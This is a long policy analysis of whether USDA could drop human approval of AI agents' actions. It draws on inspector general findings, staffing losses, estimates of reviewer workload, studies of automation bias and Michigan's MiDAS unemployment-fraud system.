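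The 73 are AI uses, whereas an ATO covers a whole system, so some of them may have run inside larger systems that had their own ATOs. That would make the result less alarming than it sounds. But the department's IT office agreed with the finding, and an ATO signed before a system included AI would be little evidence of how risky the AI is.

The inspectors also chose eight uses that seemed likely to be high-impact and asked for the documents showing how USDA had classified them. The IT office had not performed or documented its reviews as required. The inspectors didn't pick the eight at random, so the result can't be generalized to the other 74, but these were the cases in which a review mattered most.

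USDA had met four of the seven M-25-21 requirements that USDA OIG checked. It had appointed a chief AI officer and published a compliance plan, an AI strategy and an inventory. It had not updated its IT policies or produced a generative AI policy, both due on 29 December 2025, and it had not put the minimum practices for high-impact AI in place by 3 April 2026. Fieldwork ended shortly before the April deadline, but the inspectors discussed their findings with the IT office on 23 April, so the department had a chance to correct the findings.

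Even the figure of 82 is uncertain, because USDA compiles its inventory by asking the people responsible for AI uses to report them, and the inspectors could not verify that the list was complete. They warned of "shadow AI", tools that employees use without the IT department's approval. Rojas said he would let agents run without a person only if an agency had analyzed its networks, which is difficult if the agency doesn't know what AI is on them.

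The inspectors and the department explain these gaps differently. USDA OIG concluded that USDA had prioritized deploying AI over security and governance. The department's explanation is closer to Rojas's. Christopher Alvares, then its chief data and AI officer, wrote in *USDA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) that limited funding and resources made it hard to implement AI effectively "in an austere budget environment". Both explanations may be right, since an agency with little money still chooses what to do first. But Alvares drew a different lesson from the shortage than Rojas did, warning that it increased "the risk of improper deployments".

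### What USDA promised

The inspector general made four recommendations, and USDA agreed to all of them.

USDA's first promised date was 30 June 2026, for keeping its AI inventory up to date. It said it would add an AI checklist to every IT purchase, and the chief AI officer or a delegate would approve or deny each one. By 30 September, it was to have a department-wide regulation requiring an impact assessment for every AI use. Finally, by 31 December 2026, it is to review its IT policies, revise them where needed, and have a process for checking risks and authorizations before AI goes onto its network.

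Two of the four dates had passed when Rojas spoke in October. Neither USDA nor the inspector general appears to have announced whether the department met them. The inspector general accepted the department's plans in May, and the department has a year from then to carry them out.

The checklist applies only when USDA buys something, but vendors often add AI to products that an agency already owns. Alvares listed the pace of these additions among the department's problems. The fourth recommendation should help, since USDA promised to review authorized systems for newly introduced AI. Until that process exists, an ordinary software update could bring an AI agent into the department without anyone deciding to allow it.

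### The better side of the record

USDA scored 4 out of 5 in its 2025 information security audit, the level at which federal auditors generally consider a security program effective. The score supports Rojas's confidence in the department's networks. It doesn't contradict the AI inspection, because the audit graded security across the department, while the inspection checked whether particular AI uses had gone through the process. If the audit started from the department's authorization records, it could also have missed the 73 AI uses that weren't in them.

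According to the October 2025 compliance plan, a review board that includes security, legal and civil rights staff had considered more than 30 proposals for generative AI and let over two dozen move to an exploration phase. The plan also describes how the department automatically enforces some of its generative AI rules through its cloud services, an approach similar in aim to what Rojas wants.

Its most interesting safeguard is a "red team", a group that tries to get around an AI product's protections before release. According to Alvares, the team found "numerous major and minor issues" that ordinary IT testing had missed, and products need a clean result from it. The members are volunteers from across the department who also have other jobs. Their work seems useful, but the plan includes no figures on how many products they test or how long the testing takes.

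Other parts of the plan look weaker in light of the inspection. Alvares wrote that he reviewed every use in the inventory to see whether it was high-impact, but the inspectors could not get evidence of this for the eight uses they chose. He expected to publish a regulation on AI, with an appendix on generative AI, in the fall of 2025, but the IT office later told the inspectors that it had not updated or developed any policies. That left the department with interim guidance from October 2023. Alvares relied for the time being on "evidence and testimonials" from the products' leaders to judge whether AI products met the minimum practices. USDA was considering an outside testing contract instead, and still was in March 2026.

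Rojas named "a really good risk management framework" as a condition for letting agents work without a person. USDA may have had one for its IT systems in general, but in May 2026 it was not applying the framework to most of its known AI uses, so the department did not meet his condition.

### Where USDA could lawfully drop approval

The table applies these rules to the tasks from the previous section and SNAP. Its classifications are judgments, because USDA would have to look at each system and its context.

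| Task | Position under the rules | Can AI act without prior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing unused staff accounts | Usually not high-impact | Yes, if the system has an ATO |
| Installing software patches | Usually not high-impact | Yes, if the system has an ATO |
| Sorting security alerts | Depends on what the system protects | Usually; if high-impact, a person must be able to intervene |
| Choosing farms for bird-flu inspection | Unclear; may affect food safety or human health | Probably, with suitable oversight |
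| Releasing a crop forecast | Not on OMB's presumed list | M-25-21 probably allows it; other rules on official statistics may not |
| Refusing a farm loan | Presumed high-impact | Only with other suitable oversight and an appeal, or under a waiver |
| Deciding SNAP eligibility | Reserved for state merit-system employees | No |

Rojas's proposal is lawful for much of an IT security office's work and needs no new policy from OMB. Federal rules don't require a human to approve each action involving patches or staff accounts. They do require an authorization to operate (ATO), which a senior official signs for a whole system. Preparing an ATO takes real work, but the number needed grows with the number of systems, not the number of actions each system takes. A shortage of people to approve individual actions is therefore a poor excuse for not having an ATO.

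The federal rules don't always match the harm an AI system could cause. A crop forecast that moves markets fits none of OMB's high-impact categories well, but OMB presumes AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for deciding even a small federal loan.

A waiver would matter most for loans. If an AI agent refused applications and sent the department a weekly report, nobody could step in before a farmer received the refusal. USDA would have to convince OMB that this was suitable oversight or get a waiver from its own chief AI officer. As of October 2025, the department had no waiver criteria of its own and planned to create a form when someone needed one.

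Such a waiver would not help with SNAP, because the chief AI officer can waive OMB's practices but not an act of Congress. A state that wanted AI to make the final decision would need either a change in the law or a demonstration project approved by the Food and Nutrition Service, though the law may not allow one for software.

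## How many staff and contractors USDA has lost

USDA's workforce fell by about 20 percent between December 2024 and March 2026, from about 91,000 employees to about 73,000. These figures come from *Department of Agriculture*, released on 9 November 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Losses ranged from 12 percent at the Forest Service to 41 percent at the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which funds research. Bureaucracy Times' *USDA Lost More Than 18,000 Workers as GAO Questioned Analysis Behind Reorganization* (2026) gives GAO's exact figure for the drop, 18,376 people, and reports about 25,400 departures and 7,200 hires between January 2025 and March 2026.

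If Rojas meant people by "resources", he was right that USDA has far fewer. But his argument depends on whether the department lost the people who could check an AI system's work, which the total doesn't show.

### Why the counts differ

*Under Trump, the Department of Agriculture Has Ditched Conservation and Climate Efforts* (Gustin and Aldhous, 2026), published by Inside Climate News, puts the loss at 21 percent in 2025 alone. That is compatible with GAO's 20 percent over a longer period, because USDA's headcount rises and falls with the seasons. The department takes on 8,000 to 10,000 temporary workers in spring and summer, according to internal plans from 2025 that a lawyer for federal unions filed in court with the *Declaration of Jessica M. Levy in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion* (Levy, 2026). A count that ends in March may already include some of them. The Congressional Research Service's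 figure of about 71,000 employees for February 2026 would make the loss 22 percent.

The USDA Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Department of Agriculture Staffing Levels* (2025) uses a different method and counts 20,306 departures between 12 January and 14 June 2025, or 18 percent of 110,384 employees. This count leaves out new hires and includes people from the day they agreed to resign, even if they stayed on the payroll for months. The starting number also seems to include more than 8,000 elected farm committee members, who work an average of an hour and a half a month.

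GAO's 20 percent is the better measure of how many people USDA has, but it understates how much experience left, because departures alone came to 28 percent of the original workforce. MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations, Analysis Finds* reports that when agencies across the government refilled jobs, they often hired at a more junior level. A reviewer has to know the work well enough to recognize a mistake, so a new hire may take years to replace an expert.

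### How people left

The inspector general attributed 15,114 of the 20,306 departures to the Deferred Resignation Program, under which employees agreed to quit and, Agri-Pulse reported, could keep drawing pay until the end of September 2025. Nearly half of all the departures fell in the two-week pay period from 20 April to 3 May 2025.

Another 1,996 people resigned in the ordinary way, 1,280 retired, and the inspector general listed 1,636 under "termination". A USDA spokesperson told the farm news service DTN that this last group includes temporary employees whose terms had ended as well as people who were fired (*USDA's Staffing Cuts Detailed*, 2025), and the inspector general's list of personnel codes confirms this.

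Because the program was voluntary, employees largely decided which skills USDA would lose. The department said in its April 2025 plan that many support staff, in areas such as IT, contracting and personnel, had already signed up to leave, and that it would review each function "in the coming weeks" to see how many were going.

### What the office moves could add

In July 2025 USDA announced that it would move about 2,600 of its 4,600 Washington-area positions to regional hubs. Employees who refuse to move will effectively resign or retire, according to *Internal docs show USDA reorganization aims to gut agency, unions say* (Kanu and Yarrow, 2026). Deputy Secretary Stephen Vaden told senators that he expected more than half to move. If half refused, USDA would lose about 1,300 more people, which is less than 2 percent of the department but 28 percent of its Washington-area staff.

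After USDA moved two research agencies to Kansas City in an earlier relocation, productivity fell at both and the staff there were less experienced, according to a 2023 GAO study that Precision Farming Dealer describes. The IT office may be less affected this time, because two of its main locations, Kansas City and Fort Collins, were already on the department's list of hubs.

These moves explain little of the shortage Rojas described. A federal judge paused them in September 2026 and, a week before Rojas spoke, blocked the department from moving the 2,600 employees or closing their offices while a lawsuit continues (Heckman, 2026, *A judge just put USDA's employee relocation plans on ice*). In November the judge refused to lift the order (Heckman, 2026, *USDA's request to lift stay on employee relocations denied by federal judge*). Some employees may have quit early to avoid moving, but nobody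 seems to have published a count.

### IT and security staff

The Office of the Chief Information Officer had 1,580 employees at the end of 2024. By mid-June 2025, 357 of them had left or agreed to leave, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General. That is 23 percent of the office's staff, compared with 18 percent across the department.

USDA's budget documents seem to contradict this. The notes for fiscal 2026 list 1,581 permanent full-time employees in the office on 30 September 2024, and the notes for fiscal 2027 list 1,547 a year later, a drop of only 34. The date probably explains most of the discrepancy, because people who took the resignation offer could still be on the payroll on 30 September 2025. New hires and transfers from other parts of USDA could explain the rest. A later headcount would show how many people the office lost, but USDA does not appear to have published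 one.

Even a current headcount for the Chief Information Officer's office would leave out the IT staff who work in the department's agencies. USDA planned to centralize their work. Its April 2025 plan said the offices taking over such support functions might grow, while the total number of people doing the work would be "significantly decreased". So the Chief Information Officer's staff could stay the same size while USDA as a whole lost many of its IT workers.

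Security staff may have fared better than other IT workers. The department's March 2025 plan listed cybersecurity in the Chief Information Officer's office among its essential positions, along with food inspectors and wildland firefighters. But neither the inspector general nor the budget notes list security staff separately from the rest of the office, so it is unclear how many stayed. In the 2025 security audit, the department earned a good score for the first time, and its security operations center received the highest possible rating for incident response. The cuts had apparently not weakened these functions by then, though the audit may have come too early to show the effects.

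There is clearer evidence that the IT office's core staff is shrinking. Congress directly funds this core, about 8 percent of the office's staff, and USDA's other units pay for the rest through a shared fund. The office had 122 directly funded positions in 2025, expected 102 in 2026 and requested 97 for 2027. USDA attributed the 2026 reduction to "voluntary staff separations" and administrative savings. The loss of 20 positions matters more than it might seem because this small group includes people who work on cybersecurity policy and AI governance.

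Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) describes a similar problem across the government. Many of the AI specialists agencies had recently hired were still on probation when the cuts began, which made them easy to dismiss. The analysis has no separate count for USDA.

### The people who know the subject

Most review of AI output would fall to subject specialists rather than IT staff. A loan officer is better placed to judge a loan refusal, and a statistician to judge a crop forecast. The inspector general's figures show how staffing changed in the parts of USDA that handle the tasks discussed earlier.

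| Part of USDA | Related task | Staff at end of 2024 | Departures by mid-June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Information Officer's office | Accounts, patches, security alerts | 1,580 | 357 (23%) |
| Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service | Bird-flu inspection | 8,435 | 2,105 (25%) |
| National Agricultural Statistics Service | Crop forecasts | 805 | 275 (34%) |
| Farm Service Agency, excluding county office staff | Farm loans | 3,402 | 806 (24%) |
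| Food, Nutrition, and Consumer Services | Supervising SNAP | 1,842 | 579 (31%) |
| National Appeals Division | Appeals by farmers | 68 | 13 (19%) |

All of these lost a larger share than the department as a whole. Bureaucracy Times, using GAO figures, reports that the statistics service had lost 37 percent of its staff by March 2026. But the inspector general counted everyone from economists to office managers, so the table doesn't show how many of the remaining staff are qualified to review a forecast or a loan.

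The last row supports Rojas's proposal but also shows a problem with it. If an AI agent acts first and people check later, someone has to hear the complaints. The division that hears farmers' appeals had only 68 people and lost 13 of them within five months.

### What happened to contractors

According to Will's paraphrase, Rojas also blamed a loss of contract support, which is much harder to check. USDA committed about $11.8 billion to contracts in fiscal 2024, according to the internal plan filed with Levy's declaration. IT was one of the three largest areas, along with food purchases and wildfires, but the plan includes no separate total for it. The department's whole IT portfolio is worth about $3 billion and covers much more than contractors who could review AI.

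The few published contract figures cover only the IT office's direct budget. The office spent $14.4 million in 2025 on advisory and other services from outside the government, and expected to spend $13.6 million in 2026. That cut of about 6 percent is too small on its own to explain why human review would have become untenable. But most of the office's work is paid for through the shared fund, where contract losses could be much larger.

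In its direct budget for 2027, USDA requested $2.2 million for advisory services, down from $7.4 million the year before, and $59.5 million for other outside services, up from $6.3 million. Much of the larger request is apparently meant to modernize the systems that farmers use to apply for programs. USDA seems to be changing what it buys from contractors more than giving them up. But new software for farmers won't provide anyone to check an AI agent's decisions, so Rojas could still be right that the contract help he needs is gone.

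### The dispute over the cuts

USDA's leaders present the smaller workforce as an improvement. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins says the reorganization will bring employees closer to farmers. The internal plans compare staffing with December 2019, before the pandemic, and aim to remove duplicated support work while preserving food inspectors, firefighters and front-line staff who serve farmers. But the April 2025 plan would also close 317 of the Farm Service Agency's county offices, based on how much they are used. Merging support work makes sense, since several USDA agencies ran their own personnel and contracting offices. The success of the cuts depends on whether the remaining staff can do the work, and GAO found the department's case weakest on that point.

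GAO asked USDA five times between September 2025 and April 2026 for the analysis behind its reorganization. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO received data on building attendance and a 2024 report about the Forest Service's finances, but nothing showing how USDA reached its decisions. Rollins dismissed the review as "veiled partisan shenanigans" (Heckman, 2026, *Planning behind USDA employee relocations 'unknown,' after agency chief rebuffs watchdog's review*). Her criticism would be more persuasive if USDA had produced the analysis, but GAO did not conclude that the reorganization was wrong. Most of the people who took the resignation offer had signed up before USDA announced the reorganization, so the missing analysis is better evidence about the office moves than about those earlier departures.

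The unions also argue that USDA designed the moves to make people quit. Their best evidence is in the April 2025 plan, where USDA explained how it would reach its target for staff cuts and, as part of that, anticipated that "a significant number" would refuse to relocate. This shows that USDA counted on refusals, though it could also have had other reasons for moving the offices. The plan called for a 23 percent cut from all causes, including resignation offers and ordinary turnover, so Kanu and Yarrow overstate this when they write that USDA expected nearly a quarter of its employees to quit rather than relocate.

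The judge blocked the moves on narrower grounds, finding that the reorganization probably broke limits Congress had put on USDA's spending, according to Law360's *Unions, Nonprofits Get USDA Reorganization Plan Blocked*. The ruling does not bring back the staff who took the resignation offer.

### A shortage by choice

USDA planned most of this shortage. In March 2025 it expected at least 15,000 voluntary departures that fiscal year and did not intend to refill most of the positions. A month later it set a target of reducing its staff by 23,177. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) attributes the 2025 cuts across the government to presidential directives, and the steps agencies took included limiting hiring for most positions.

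Those limits left room for exceptions. Agencies refilled about 20,600 positions vacated through deferred resignation, according to an analysis described in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026). The Office of Personnel Management disputed the findings and pointed out that about 85 percent of those who left had not been replaced. USDA can evidently hire when its leaders consider the work important enough. Its Natural Resources Conservation Service, which helps farmers protect soil and water, planned to hire 272 people in 2026, according to Farm Policy News' *Farmers Struggling to Get Services from Depleted USDA Workforce*.

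USDA could also pay for some reviewers. Restoring the 25 directly funded IT positions lost between 2025 and 2027 would cost about $3.5 million a year at the average salary in the budget notes. In the same request, the department asked Congress for an extra $55 million for its farm systems. Those systems may well be a better use of the money, but funding them instead would be a choice USDA made.

USDA could also do less work. Its March 2025 plan named 21 offices or functions to eliminate, so the department was willing to give up some work entirely. Other options are to give AI agents fewer tasks or make approvals faster. The IT office says it automated the approval process for IT purchasing plans and cut the time from 21 days to 5. If officials still make the final decision, this is a small example of saving time without dropping human approval.

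In Rojas's defense, an IT program manager controls almost none of this. He can't lift a hiring limit or rewrite the department's budget, and his superiors want more AI. If his team has too few people to approve every action, telling him that the shortage was avoidable doesn't help him get the work done. For someone in his position, "untenable" may be accurate.

But Rojas was speaking about government as a whole, and the people who run it do control hiring, contracts and the pace of AI adoption. If they accept his conclusion, they avoid deciding whether the reviewers were worth keeping. Even a manager with a fixed staff usually has some control over which tasks go to an agent first, and can start with software patches while leaving the most important approvals to the remaining staff.

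## How much work human review takes and how many errors it catches

Rojas called human review untenable without saying how many reviewers it would take. A manager can estimate that from four numbers:

Reviewers needed = actions per year × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ minutes one person works per year

Reviewing every action of a hypothetical agent that performs 500,000 actions a year would take about 28 people, if each review takes six minutes and each person works 1,800 hours a year. If a fifth of those reviewers left, roughly the share of its workforce that USDA has lost, the rest could still review every action, but they would have only 4.8 minutes for each.

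A staff cut of that size makes full review more hurried, but not impossible. Growth in the agent's output matters much more. Losing a fifth of the reviewers reduces the time available for each review as much as a 25 percent increase in actions would, and an agent's output can grow by far more than that. At 5 million actions a year, full review would take 278 people, which few offices could have spared even before the cuts.

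Even then, an office doesn't have to review every action. If it reviews only the riskiest 5 percent of the original 500,000 and spends half an hour on each, it needs about seven people. They would cost about $1 million a year at the average salary in USDA's budget notes for its directly funded IT staff.

### Choosing what to review

Suppose 1 percent of the agent's actions are wrong, or 5,000 errors a year, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors in the actions they review. Suppose also that half of all errors are in the riskiest 5 percent of actions.

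| What people review | Reviewers | Errors stopped | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, 6 minutes each | 28 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| A random 5 percent, 30 minutes each | 7 | 150 | 4,850 |
| The riskiest 5 percent, 30 minutes each | 7 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

Reviewing only the riskiest actions takes a quarter as many people as full review, but it stops half as many errors and lets 1,500 more through. That may be acceptable if the errors are wrongly closed staff accounts, but it would be hard to defend if they were wrongly refused farm loans.

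The result depends mostly on how well the office can tell which actions are risky. If its ranking is no better than chance, reviewing the "riskiest" 5 percent stops 150 errors instead of 1,500. The office can find this out only by also checking some actions it ranked as safe. A random sample is therefore worth reviewing even though it stops few errors, because it lets the office measure how many errors the ranking misses.

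*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a food aid system in which AI flags cases that probably contain a payment error and people try to correct them. When reviewers look only at flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the target if reviewers correct 60 percent of the real errors flagged, and 21 reach it if they correct all of them. Adding ordinary review of other cases raises those numbers to 24 and 27, because people can find kinds of error that the AI cannot detect. Raising the AI's detection rate from 60 to 100 percent makes about as much difference as raising the reviewers' correction rate by the same amount. These results come from assumed rates, not a trial in a real state, but they suggest that a state could gain about as much from better reviewers as from better software.

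The share of work that needs review also varies between AI products. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. At six minutes per review, the hypothetical office would need eleven reviewers for the first system and eight for the second. An agency short of staff should ask a vendor how much review a product needs, as well as how accurate it is.

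Whether a review is worth the time depends on how much harm it prevents. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through an example in which fully checking a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every line then saves time if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contain an error. When people review all of the hypothetical agent's actions, they stop one error for every 167 reviews, which takes them nearly 17 hours. When they review only the riskiest actions, stopping an error takes a little over eight hours. Correcting a wrongly closed account probably takes less time than that, but a farmer who misses a planting season loses far more.

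Reviewers can also block correct actions. If the 28 reviewers wrongly blocked 1 percent of the correct actions, they would block 4,950, more than the 3,000 errors they stopped. Reviewing only the riskiest 5 percent of actions would reduce those false alarms to 225. When errors are rare, having people review every action can do more harm than good, even if the reviewers are fairly careful.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

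A catch rate of 60 percent is a guess, and measured rates vary widely. The largest recent experiment suggests that they depend heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. They told participants that the figures came from an AI, but had prepared the figures and planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82 percent of errors in the digits and 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required applying a definition from the instructions. Tossing a coin would have caught half of those errors, but would also have rejected half of the correct figures.

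Checking a loan refusal is probably more like applying the definitions than comparing digits, because the reviewer has to know the lending rules and how they apply to that farm.

Beck and colleagues also tested what might make people more careful. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect, though it was only £0.75. People who were skeptical of AI missed fewer errors. Participants who had to enter the right value for any figure they rejected made fewer rejections, including of correct figures, but their accuracy was about the same. This suggests that people will approve more if an approval screen requires a written explanation to refuse but only one click to approve.

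An agent's work can be harder to check than a single figure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. They did more checking than the task required in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given, which could not be relied on to reveal the defect. In five others, they produced a result that showed the defect but did not notice it. When they missed a defect, they usually still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

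Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to fixing the code, so participants who missed the defect might not have caught it with five more minutes. If a good review of the hypothetical agent's actions took 10.8 minutes, reviewing all of them would require 50 people instead of 28.

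Reviewers in the experiment also improved quickly. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28 percent to 51 percent. They still checked about as often, but they aimed their checks better and were more likely to understand the results. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Programming skill seemed to matter as well. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Frequent use of AI agents did not help. If the same holds at USDA, replacing experienced staff with people who are merely used to AI would weaken review.

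Rojas wants agents to report back, but another small study suggests that making reports more readable is not enough for people to catch errors reliably. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether an agent's answers were correct. Half were wrong. Participants saw either a standard record of the agent's steps or a redesigned one that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They judged 73 percent of answers correctly with the standard record and 77 percent with the redesigned one, taking about four minutes per answer with both.

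The researchers' figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either version. The small improvement came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. The redesign also made them more confident, especially when they accepted a wrong answer. In those cases, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. An official reading a tidy summary of a day's work could easily make the same mistake.

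### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it can lead people to act on wrong advice and overlook problems the system failed to flag. The report adds that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

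*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced. These figures may overstate the problem in practice, because real products may be wrong less often and radiologists in a clinic have more at stake.

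Two newer experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above a threshold. In another 29, they corrected a mistake after good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) recorded automation bias in 9.0 percent of cases among members of the public and 3.9 percent among US Army cadets at West Point.

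These percentages are not directly comparable with the radiologists' results because they don't cover wrong advice alone. But in both newer experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them. A loan officer could do the same by reading the file before opening the agent's recommendation. This takes about as long as deciding the case without an agent, so it makes sense for a small number of important decisions but not for half a million routine ones.

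In the tissue estimates, time pressure did not make people abandon correct judgments more often, but it did make their mistakes larger. An office that cuts its review time could therefore do more damage even if the number of errors stays the same.

Experts can show automation bias even when working in their own field. The radiologists did, and physicians in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Expertise may still give USDA's reviewers some protection. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers four studies that found no automation bias, all with experts doing tasks from their own field. Many of the studies that did find it relied on online workers with no stake in the answer.

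Doctors do much better at correcting notes that software has transcribed from speech. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. This is probably because a doctor who was in the room already knows what the note should say. In simulations with AI-drafted notes, editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per note, so good review doesn't always take long, but it requires a reviewer who knows the right answer from a source other than the AI.

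### When the work outgrows the reviewers

The best support for Rojas's claim comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a software firm with ample money for AI. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief told them to double their output with AI within a year. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

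By April 2026 the developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so the load on each one doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 percent to 68 percent, while the share checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent.

The share of changes on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39 percent to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Part of the move away from human review was the company's choice, because late in the study it began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. But the people who still reviewed changes seem to have spread limited attention over more work, as expected from the staffing formula.

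Obvious failures did not increase. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. This supports Rojas, because the company gave up much of its human review without an evident drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, outages and long-term maintenance problems. Software is also a favorable case, because automatic tests catch some mistakes and developers can usually reverse a bad change, while few of USDA's decisions about people can be tested that way.

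### Does a reviewer improve on the AI?

A reviewer who catches some errors may introduce others, so a person and an AI together have to do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. That margin was slightly larger for tasks where people chose between set options, as officials do when they approve or refuse.

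When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI improved their results, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and an AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time and people 55 percent. Together they reached 69 percent, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

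An update from October 2026 covers generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone. They again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations, though only 171 results allowed that comparison. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task, but the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

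These findings support removing the reviewer from some tasks. If an agent is better than the staff at deciding which software patch to install first, asking staff to approve its choices will probably make those choices worse. But an agency needs to measure how well both perform before it can claim the agent is better. Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, and a reviewer who makes a few more small mistakes may still be worth having if they prevent one very large one.

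### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan has already tried letting software make decisions about people and leaving them to object afterwards. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find fraud in unemployment claims. The state wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). It also laid off many of the agency's staff because it had the software, which left few people to check the results. Rojas wants to rely on software because government has cut staff, so few people would be left to check its results either.

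Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reconstructs the process from interviews and court documents. MiDAS compared employers' records with claimants' records and flagged possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's mailbox on the benefits website, which people who no longer claimed benefits had little reason to open. Claimants had ten days to respond before the system sent a letter charging them with fraud. If they did not appeal within 30 days, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Most cases between 2013 and 2015 went through this process without human review.

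The agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud findings in 2014, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015). The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known figure about MiDAS, an error rate of 93 percent. The figure comes from an early, partial review. By then the state had checked 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). It had started with the cases that the computer decided alone.

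The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures, which are lower than the earlier ones. The computer had decided 40,195 cases by itself, and the state reversed 85 percent of those fraud findings. In another 22,589 cases, the computer had made the first finding and then referred the case to an investigator, and the state reversed 44 percent of those.

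The error rate was about half as high when humans were involved, but the process still wrongly accused people of fraud 44 percent of the time, which is terrible. Human involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the cases that reached an investigator may have been stronger to begin with.

According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal did not always mean that the claimant was owed money. MiDAS could detect that two records disagreed, but a mismatch is weak evidence of intent, so a person had to ask the claimant.

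The investigators' high error rate had a simpler cause. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over all the weeks in it. Someone who worked in January and lost the job in February therefore appeared to be earning wages in March while claiming benefits. This method, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed, accounted for 72 percent of the reversals in staff-handled cases at the halfway point of that review, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An investigator who applied the method correctly would have confirmed the computer's mistake, and more time per case would not have helped unless the investigator could also question the method.

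Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained also point to a major fault in loading data into the $47 million system, so that it often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

The remaining safeguard, the right to appeal, caught few errors. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases. Another 62,784 cases were not appealed, and the state later reversed about 70 percent of those. An agency that looked only at appeals would have seen about 7 percent of the cases and would not have known how many of the others were wrong.

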